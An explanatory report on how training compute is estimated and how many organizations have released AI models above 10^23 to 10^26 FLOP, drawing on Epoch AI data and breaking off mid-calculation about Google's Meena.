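# How many organizations have trained AI models above given compute thresholds, 2018 to 2026

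## Training compute, thresholds and the databases that record them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run global trends, defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second completes roughly 10^20 in a day. It would need about three years to reach 10^23 FLOP, and about three thousand years to reach 10^26. Developers reach these totals in weeks or months by running thousands of chips at once.

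Most public figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, so its conventions matter most here. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Some software reports that step as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, as chip makers do when they quote speeds. That factor of two is enough to move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI's *Estimation* adds that operations at low numerical precision count in full, and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same. A model's total also includes the compute that went into any base model its developer started from, which makes it harder to say who did the training.

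### Why the lines sit at powers of ten

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute used as a cutoff for counting models or their developers. Compute is used because it correlates with ability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests. People watch particular thresholds partly because laws use them. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and California's SB 53 also sets its threshold in FLOP, according to *FLOP around and find out*.

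A fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP applies the same test to models from 2020 and 2026, although nothing special happens to a model at exactly that amount of compute. Epoch AI also labels models "frontier" if they were among the top five by training compute when they came out. That label isn't useful for counting the organizations that have learned to train large models, because only a handful of developers can be in the top five at any moment.

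The table gives a model on either side of each threshold. The figures are estimates or reported values from Epoch AI.

| Threshold | A model below it | A model above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| 10^24 FLOP | Llama 2-70B (Meta, 2023), about 8 × 10^23 | Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023), 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, 2024), 7.9 × 10^24 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023), 2.1 × 10^25 |
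| 10^26 FLOP | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024), 3.8 × 10^25 | Grok-3 (xAI, 2025), 4.6 × 10^26 |

GPT-3 was trained with roughly 10^23 FLOP, and 10^25 FLOP is a little below the training compute of GPT-4. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 cloud prices. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).

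A few models have compute figures exactly equal to a threshold, so whether they count depends on whether the rule is "more than" or "at least". Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assigns the same figure to its successor, Inflection-2.5. Epoch AI's list of models at this scale requires "at least" 10^25 FLOP, so it includes the company, but a list requiring "more than" 10^25 would not.

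### One database, presented several ways

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 24 November 2026 as the latest update of Epoch AI's database, which then held over 3,700 models dating from 1950 to the present. The requirements for inclusion are fairly easy to meet. A model must be reliably documented, learn from data and have actually been trained. Filling in the fields for each model is harder. Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents those fields, gives a developer for 98% of 3,731 models but training compute for only 1,429, or 38%. Many of the models without a compute figure are presumably small and never came near a threshold. Others are among the largest, and because their developers disclose very little, Epoch AI estimates what it can from hardware, model size or test scores.

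One of the two subsets that matter for counting developers is large-scale models, which are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues built this subset in early 2024 by going through benchmark leaderboards, the model repository Hugging Face and search results in 15 languages besides English. They found 81 such models, plus 86 more that might qualify but had no confirmed training details. The current database flags 521 models as large-scale, but these also include models that only may have passed 10^23 FLOP, so 521 is not an exact count of models above the threshold.

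The other subset is notable models, 1,128 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it meets any one of several tests:

- it advanced the state of the art
- it has over 5,000 citations
- it has over a million monthly users
- it cost over a million dollars to train, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is more
- it has comparable historical significance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable

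Training compute is not itself a criterion for notability, so the notable subset misses many models at the lower thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP and considered only 156 of them notable. Counting organizations above 10^23 FLOP from the notable models alone would therefore leave out many smaller developers. The problem should be much smaller at the highest thresholds, because a model that costs tens of millions of dollars nearly always meets the cost criterion.

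Our World in Data republishes the same records as charts. Its charts *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) and *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) draw on Epoch AI's large-scale file. *Notable AI models* plots the notable subset and marks whether the developer reported each compute figure or Epoch AI estimated it. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), also uses the notable subset. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data are "not a census" of AI models. It counts 2025 models by organization, with OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) having the most, but applies no compute threshold.

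If Epoch AI has a model's compute wrong or has missed a developer, the error appears in all of these publications, so their agreement is not corroboration.

Alan Thompson's *Models Table*, on the website LifeArchitect.ai, is a separate list of more than 800 language models, with columns for the lab, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training text and the month of announcement. It has no column for training compute or country. For many models, compute can be estimated as about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) of training text. But a growing number of models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the table gives the total. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time, so using the total would overstate its compute more than tenfold, which is the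 gap between one threshold and the next. For closed models, the parameter counts can only be guesses. The table is also not fully independent of Epoch AI's data, because the *Epoch Database Guide* lists it as a source of models to add. It is useful mainly for spotting developers that Epoch AI may have overlooked.

### Past years keep changing

Every count reflects the database as it stood on a given day. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but it reports lags of months for less prominent ones. The count for the latest year in any series is therefore too low when first published, and the counts for earlier years keep rising.

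The AI Index shows how large the revisions can be. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 40 notable models from the United States and 15 from China for 2024. A year later, using a snapshot from 12 February 2026, Stanford HAI counted 50 and 30 for 2025 and described both as declines from 2024. If both editions are right, the 2024 counts must have risen above 50 and 30 after the first edition was published, which means China's more than doubled.

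Epoch AI has also changed its definition of a frontier model, which covered the top ten models in September 2025 and later only the top five. Its pages give two different citation minimums for a highly cited model, 1,000 and 5,000. The 10^23 threshold has not changed, which is another reason to use fixed thresholds.

### From models to organizations

None of these sources publishes a yearly count of organizations above each threshold. Producing one requires taking a list of models, keeping those above the threshold and counting the distinct developers. The result can be quite different from the number of models. For example, eight of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed at 10^25 FLOP or more by mid-2025 are OpenAI's, and together they count as one organization.

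The annual count is the number of distinct organizations that released at least one model above a threshold in a calendar year. The cumulative count is the number that had done so by a given date. An organization enters the cumulative count at its first crossing, the release date of its earliest model above the threshold, and stays in it even if it never trains another. Annual counts do not add up to the cumulative count because an organization that releases models above the threshold in several years is counted in each of them.

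The "release" date in Epoch AI's records may be the date of publication, announcement or release. Training normally ended some time before, so a run that finished in December can easily be counted in the following year. Occasionally the date comes before training ends. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is among the 33, although Epoch AI notes that it was still in training. The records omit models that developers never reveal. The number of organizations that have trained a large model is also a poor guide to how many could, a question that Rahman and colleagues considered worth studying but beyond the scope of their work.

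Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually with far less compute than the original run. Epoch AI counts only distinct training runs in its projections, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, as one model. This doesn't affect a count of organizations, since DeepSeek developed both. Fine-tuning can distort the count when one organization fine-tunes another's model. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Since a model's total compute includes that of its base model, the institute would appear to have trained above 10^25 FLOP, although Meta did nearly all of the training. Epoch AI leaves such variants out of its 10^25 list, and a count of organizations has to do the same to avoid including those that only fine-tuned another organization's large model.

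Rahman and colleagues count a jointly developed model once for each of its developers, which probably helps explain why Hugging Face, better known for hosting other people's models, ranked among their five leading organizations. One could instead treat a formal partnership as a single developer. That seems more accurate when no partner could have paid for the training run alone, but it creates "organizations" that exist for only one model.

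Mergers and name changes also make organizations hard to count, especially Google. It owned two AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, and merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Epoch AI lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind separately in its organization field. Rahman and colleagues counted Google DeepMind as part of Google but the earlier DeepMind as a separate organization. Stanford HAI's AI Index puts all of DeepMind's work under Google. Counting distinct names could give as many as four organizations where the AI Index has one. The choice matters at 10^23 FLOP, a threshold DeepMind and Google each passed separately, but hardly at 10^25 FLOP, because the merger came only weeks after GPT-4 became the first known model above that threshold.

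An invented example shows how far the rules can pull a count apart. Suppose that five models exceed some threshold.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Arden | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| Lark | Elm, which Arden buys in 2025 | August 2024 | October 2024 |
| Kestrel | Birch and Corran, jointly | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Heron 2 | Arden | March 2025 | May 2025 |
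| Heron Tuned | Dunmore, by fine-tuning Arden's Heron | July 2025 | August 2025 |

The number of organizations above the threshold is then anything from one to five.

| Rule | Organizations | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative to the end of 2025, every developer named | Arden, Birch, Corran, Dunmore, Elm | 5 |
| The same, without fine-tuned versions | Arden, Birch, Corran, Elm | 4 |
| The same, with Elm filed under its buyer | Arden, Birch, Corran | 3 |
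| The same, with the partnership as one developer | Arden, Birch–Corran | 2 |
| Annual count for 2025 by release date, without fine-tuned versions | Arden, Birch, Corran | 3 |
| Annual count for 2025 by end of training, without fine-tuned versions | Arden | 1 |

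## How training compute is estimated when the developer does not report it

Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute was used to train a model. If the developer publishes a total, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations implied by the model's design and training data. Its next option is to calculate compute from the chips used and how long they ran, which requires more assumptions. If the developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI estimates compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

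### Totals that developers publish

A published total can be imprecise. Inflection AI's announcement, *Inflection-2*, gives the model's compute as "~10²⁵ FLOPs", which puts it exactly on the 10²⁵ threshold. The rounding hardly matters in a chart of long-run trends, but it leaves unclear which side of the threshold the model is on.

Published totals also differ in what they cover. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training Llama 3.1-405B. Pre-training is the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's definition of training compute also includes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. The difference is probably slight for a model of that period. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before about September 2024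 used 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training.

### Counting the operations

For a language model, counting operations comes down to a short formula, often called 6ND:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If the developer trains the model on the same text more than once, D includes every repeat.

According to Epoch AI, the six comes from the operations needed to train on each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second calculation lets the correction continue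 to the layer before. Across all layers, each of these two calculations takes about 2N operations, so the total is about 6N per token.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees so closely with Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta probably used the same formula. If it did, the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic.

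The 6ND formula is approximate and can give estimates that are too high or too low. It can overestimate compute because some parameters are used in almost no arithmetic. Epoch AI counted the operations in each layer of the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, and found 3.1 × 10^8 per token in the forward pass. Tripling that to include the backward pass, and multiplying by 7.5 billion tokens, gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The 6ND formula gives 9.5 × 10^18, about a third more, mainly because 62 million of the model's 210 million parameters are in tables that convert words into lists of numbers, which the computer only has to look up. This hardly matters in very large models. The lookup table in Llama 3.1-405B holds about 0.5% of the model's parameters, based on the dimensions Meta published.

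The formula also leaves out the operations that language models use to compare each token with others in the same passage. The number of these operations grows with the length of the passage. The chipmaker NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for training Llama 3.1-405B on one sequence, in a benchmark whose example uses sequences of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 1.99 × 10^16 for that many tokens, so NVIDIA's count is about 9% higher. An error of that size is small compared with the tenfold steps between thresholds.

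A much bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. N must then be the number of active parameters, the ones that a single token passes through. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B is one of these models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 36 trillion training tokens for three smaller Qwen3 models. If the large one trained on as much text, the two calculations are:

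| Parameters used for N | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Active (correct) | 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total (wrong) | 6 × 235 billion × 36 trillion | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The wrong choice would put the model well above 10^25 FLOP, when it belongs below.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to compute, even for models that use all of them on every token. *UberWeb* puts Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about twice the compute of Llama 2-70B, which is nearly nine times larger but was trained on 2 trillion tokens. An outsider therefore needs both the parameter count and the number of training tokens to estimate compute. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64% of the models in its database. It can sometimes reconstruct a missing count from a description of the network's layers, but there is no similar way to recover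 the number of training tokens.

### Starting from the chips

The second method uses what the developer reveals about its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second in the manufacturer's specifications. Utilization is the share of that maximum that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI treats 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

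Its worked example is iGPT-L, a version of ImageGPT, an image model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of running 2,500 NVIDIA V100 chips for one day.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × time | 2,500 chip-days | OpenAI |
| Seconds in a day | 86,400 | |
| Peak speed of a V100 | 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second | Specifications, assuming 16-bit numbers |
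| Utilization | 0.3 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Product | 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP | |

If the true utilization was 0.5, the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22 instead. Outsiders nearly always have to assume the utilization, since Epoch AI has a figure for only 63 of its 3,731 models. But the assumption is fairly safe. The published values that Epoch AI collected for large language models include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and Meta measured 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1-405B. If the true value is between 30% and 50%, an estimate that assumes 40% will be wrong by a third at most.

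A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 × 10^12 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 × 10^12 with 8-bit numbers, so mistaking one format for the other doubles or halves the estimate. When a developer doesn't state the format, Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for most models from before 2019 and a faster 16-bit format for large models that companies trained later.

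Llama 3.1-405B is a good test of the hardware method because its compute can also be estimated by counting operations. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page that covers the whole model family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Meta measured about 400 × 10^12 operations per second on each chip in the main configuration. Multiplying the two gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17% more than the 3.8 × 10^25 from counting operations. The chip-hours probably include interruptions and post-training, which would explain the difference.

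An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the measured speed would make a slightly less accurate estimate. With 16-bit numbers and 30% to 50% utilization, the estimate would be between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Wrongly assuming 8-bit numbers would double that range to between 6.6 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and its upper end would exceed the 10^26 threshold.

Epoch AI's notes on Llama 2-70B contain both calculations. The estimate from chip-hours is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the estimate from the formula is 8.4 × 10^23, about 9% higher.

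The hardware formula also gives a rough check on a published total. Inflection AI trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s using a mix of number formats, including 8-bit. At the 8-bit peak speed and 40% utilization, those chips would need about 29 days to perform the published 10^25 operations, a plausible length for a training run.

For most of the largest closed models, the number of chips and the training time are themselves estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The evidence for the cluster's size includes satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the two low figures give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high figures give 5.6 × 10^26. The uncertainty is somewhat narrower than this range, since the two low figures are unlikely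 to both be right, as are the two high figures, but it is still far wider than for either Llama model.

Sometimes the only available evidence is the cost of training. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI, by dividing the known training cost by a cloud provider's rental price for chips. This gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The result was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 threshold, and a slightly higher rental price would have put the model below it.

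### Inferring compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation means estimating a model's training compute from its scores on benchmark tests. Epoch AI used it for several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the 33 it had placed at 10^25 FLOP or more by mid-2025. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that usually goes with the score of the model it is estimating. Each benchmark gives one estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median.

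The curve is a sigmoid, or S-curve. Scores stay low until models reach a certain scale, then climb, and flatten out as they approach the maximum. In its simplest form, with the score as a fraction between 0 and 1 and C as training compute, the curve is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

Here m is the value of log C at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets how steeply scores rise. Solving for compute gives:

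log C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The last term grows without limit as the score approaches 1. When models score close to 1 on a test, one more correct answer can greatly increase the estimate, so the test is of little use for estimating compute.

Even in the middle of the curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a model that scores three points higher than another would seem to have used 1.8 times as much compute, but a difference in how two developers run the test could easily produce that gap. Taking the median over many benchmarks reduces this problem.

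There is good evidence that benchmark scores and training compute are related. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and used the curves to predict the scores of larger models. For combined scores on large collections of tasks, predictions for models with ten times as much compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. Scores on individual tasks were much less predictable, which is another reason to use many benchmarks.

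Predicting benchmark scores from training compute works best within one family of models. Before training Llama 3.1-405B, Meta forecast its score on a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, using the older Llama 2 models and new ones trained with at most 10^22 FLOP. The forecast was only slightly too low. But benchmark imputation has to compare models from different developers, and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) treats model families as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A developer with better training data or methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so imputation overestimates how much compute that developer used.

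Methods also improve over time, so newer models tend to outperform older ones trained with the same compute, and curves fitted to older models tend to overestimate the compute of newer ones. To limit this bias, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because it expected the closed models whose compute it was estimating to be more efficient than Llama 3.

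Epoch AI tested the method by fitting the curves without some of the models whose compute is known, then estimating the compute of those models. The last three rows come from a test that left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
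| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses only test scores, but too coarse for models near a threshold. The test included only two models with a true value between half of 10^25 and 10^25, Qwen2.5-72B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the method placed both above 10^25. It estimated Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25, compared with a true value of 7.9 × 10^24.

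Five of the seven estimates were too high. Seven estimates are too few to establish a bias, but the method would tend to overestimate compute if the held-out models were more efficient than the models used to fit the curves. The test also can't show how accurate the method is for models with undisclosed compute, because it includes only models whose compute is known. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their training compute secret and may use quite different training methods.

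Benchmark scores and hardware give different estimates for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP based on benchmark scores, which is below the 10^26 threshold, while the hardware estimates imply at least 1.2 × 10^26 at 40% utilization, which is above it. The hardware-based figure is probably more accurate. Epoch AI considers its evidence on the cluster and the length of the run stronger than its evidence on FLOP. Imputing compute from benchmark scores also gives too low a figure when a model performs poorly for the compute it used, and there are signs that GPT-4.5 did poorly for its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a competing model from Anthropic.

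### Reasoning models and video models

Epoch AI does not impute training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. These models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores therefore also reflect the compute they use while answering, so curves fitted to ordinary models do not apply to them.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could do equally well with $20 million and $2 million. Imputing compute from performance would overestimate the cheaper model's compute by a factor of nearly ten, about the gap between one threshold and the next. Epoch AI cautions that its estimate rests on limited data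 and that the savings vary between benchmarks.

Counting operations can underestimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the formula misses post-training if D includes only the pre-training text. This made little difference when post-training added about 1%. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, although Epoch AI does not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

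What belongs in the total is also becoming less clear. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. It raises similar questions about distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another, and about reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Epoch AI's own figures cover the final training run and leave out the experiments before it.

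Epoch AI lists o1, its successor o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as above 10^25 FLOP without giving a compute figure for any of them. For o1, it reasons that OpenAI probably built the model on one at least as capable as GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and had enough hardware for a run of that size. It treats the small versions, such as o1-mini, as probably below the threshold. Filtering the list for compute figures above 10^25 FLOP excludes the models without a figure. OpenAI and Google would still be counted because they have other models on the list, but a developer with only reasoning models could be missed.

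Epoch AI used a different method for video models because they have no standard benchmarks. It compared them with Movie Gen, which Meta reported training with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. People who compared videos preferred those from OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had enough computing resources for a larger run than 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI concluded that both models probably exceeded that threshold. It assumed that any video model that was released within a year of Movie Gen and produced worse results had used less compute.

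Epoch AI did not count a model as above 10^25 FLOP on quality alone. The video models Kling and Seedance also perform well, but Epoch AI did not think their developers had used that much compute to train them, given the chips available. It put them among 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could be above it. The image model Recraft V3 was near the top of the rankings in mid-2025, although its developer seemed to lack the resources for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI took this as evidence that image models can do well with much less compute, and it placed none of them above the threshold.

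Estimating training compute from a developer's resources is sensible, but it favors companies already known to own many chips. It would probably miss a less prominent developer that had quietly rented a large cluster.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI uses three main confidence labels for its records, each corresponding to a 90% interval. Its *Changelog* dates this definition to June 2024. If the labels are accurate, about one in ten true values lies outside its interval. The last column shows the interval for a model recorded at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

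| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Interval around 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 |

A record is rated Confident if the developer reported everything or if the estimate required no assumptions. It can also be rated Confident when the only unknown is utilization, because the plausible range is narrow. The medical model MedBERT is rated Likely because its developers reported training it for a week on a single V100, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Those details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

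A Speculative estimate depends almost entirely on plausible ranges for details the developer never disclosed. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, because its figure comes from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. The interval for GPT-4 contains three of the four thresholds, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. The labels are broad, and the evidence on a particular model may be better than its label suggests. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which used different terms, called the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision", a grade above speculative.

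The label applies to a whole record and describes whichever is least certain of the training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. That is usually the compute, but not always. If a developer published its total compute but not the model's size, and Epoch AI entered a rough guess for the size, the record would be labeled Speculative even though the compute figure was reliable.

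Values missing from a record don't affect its confidence label. The confidence field is filled in for 3,535 models, but only 1,429 have a compute figure, so most of the labels can't be about compute. A separate field gives the method behind each compute figure, such as hardware or operation counting, and the notes often include the calculation. For a model close to a threshold, the method and notes are more informative than the confidence label.

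## 2018 to 2023: the first organizations above 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP

By the end of 2020, three organizations had released a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP: DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. By the end of 2023, at least 29 had. Organizations first passed 10^24 FLOP in 2021 or 2022, depending on the estimates used, and about 19 had done so by the end of 2023. These counts come from two Epoch AI lists of models, the census that Rahman and colleagues published in April 2024 and a later table, *Compute-intensive models*, whose newest entries date from March 2025.

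The counts at 10^23 FLOP are minimums from 2021 onward. They include every developer of a model listed in the table at 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP or more, plus the developers of a few smaller models that Rahman and colleagues name. GPT-3 is below that cutoff, so the counts may omit a developer whose largest model used about as much training compute as GPT-3.

| Year | Models in the April 2024 census | Organizations found | Annual count | Cumulative count |
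|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | DeepMind | 1 | 1 |
| 2018 | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 | Google, OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | not stated | AI21 Labs, Baidu, DeepMind, Google, LG, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Peng Cheng Laboratory | at least 8 | at least 9 |
| 2022 | 21 | DeepMind, Google, Meta, OpenAI | at least 4 | at least 10 |
| 2023 | 42 | 22 organizations, 19 of them new | at least 22 | at least 29 |

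Like the census, the table counts DeepMind separately from Google until their merger. Attributing all of DeepMind's work to Google would lower each cumulative count from 2020 onward by one.

### How the census found its models

Rahman and colleagues began with benchmarks, because developers of leading models usually report scores on them. They looked up the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 submitted results on Papers With Code, a site that collected machine learning papers and their code. They also examined every model on that site with at least a billion parameters, and searched Hugging Face for models of at least that size with more than 100 downloads. Further candidates came from Stanford's lists of large models and from Chatbot Arena, where users choose which of two chatbots' answers they prefer.

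In each of the 15 other languages, the team tried three to six keywords in the most popular search engine and went through the first 100 results for each keyword. Chinese was among the most productive languages. Searching Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many models that the team had not known about. Searching the scholarly literature added nothing that the other methods had missed.

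The web searches covered only results from 2020 onward, so they were unlikely to find a forgotten model from 2018 or 2019. Commercial products were harder to assess, because a company can sell a chatbot without having trained the model behind it. Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT used an OpenAI model. They were almost certain that ByteDance's Tako chatbot did not use GPT-4, but they had no information on Tako's training compute. Each of these cases could change the count of organizations by one.

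The 86 unconfirmed models, which are listed separately from the 81 confirmed ones, all date from 2022 or later and have unknown compute. The list excludes models fine-tuned from other models, models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, and models whose hardware or abilities suggested a smaller training run. Because the list starts in 2022, confirming these models could raise the counts for 2022 and 2023 but not for earlier years.

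Google, Meta, DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI had the most confirmed models, but Anthropic and Alibaba rank higher if unconfirmed models are included. Of the 81 models, industry developed 71, academia two, government institutions two, and industry and academia together six. Sixty-nine were language models, and 38 were available for the public to download.

### 2017 to 2020

The first two models in the census are DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which play the board game Go. Both date from 2017 and used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The census lists no models from 2018 or 2019. The next entries are Google's chatbot Meena and then GPT-3, both from 2020.

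OpenAI came close to 10^23 FLOP in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If the true figure were 50% higher, OpenAI would have first crossed the threshold in December 2019 instead of May 2020, and the count for 2019 would be one instead of zero.

Rahman and colleagues report 11 models above 10^23 FLOP from 2020 in their summary, but only two in their main text. The lower figure fits the rest of their data much better. They count 81 models in total, including 21 from 2022 and 42 from 2023, which leaves 18 for all other periods. If 11 of those came from 2020 and two from 2017, only five would remain for 2021 and the first three months of 2024 together. *Compute-intensive models* includes five from 2021 alone, even without those below 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

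The 11 may be the running total at the end of 2021. In that case there were seven models in 2021 and seven in early 2024, and the total at the end of 2022 was 11 + 21 = 32. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a snapshot from October 2024, also gives 32 for 2022. This suggests that the reading is correct, but the match could be a coincidence, since Epoch AI had been revising the data in the meantime.

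The October snapshot has five models "by 2020". This is probably also a running total, because the same series ends with 127 confirmed models in 2024, and adding the 94 unconfirmed models gives 221, the total given elsewhere on the page. Subtracting the two AlphaGo models leaves three for 2018 to 2020, one more than in April. Epoch AI does not name the additional model, so it could belong to a fourth organization.

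Meena's place above the threshold is also less secure than it looks. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates its compute from the hardware. Google trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 cores of its TPU v3 chips, which the commenter converts to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But Epoch AI's notes for a different model count two cores to a chip and give each chip a peak speed of 1.23 × 10^14 operations per second. With those values and the commenter's 33% utilization:

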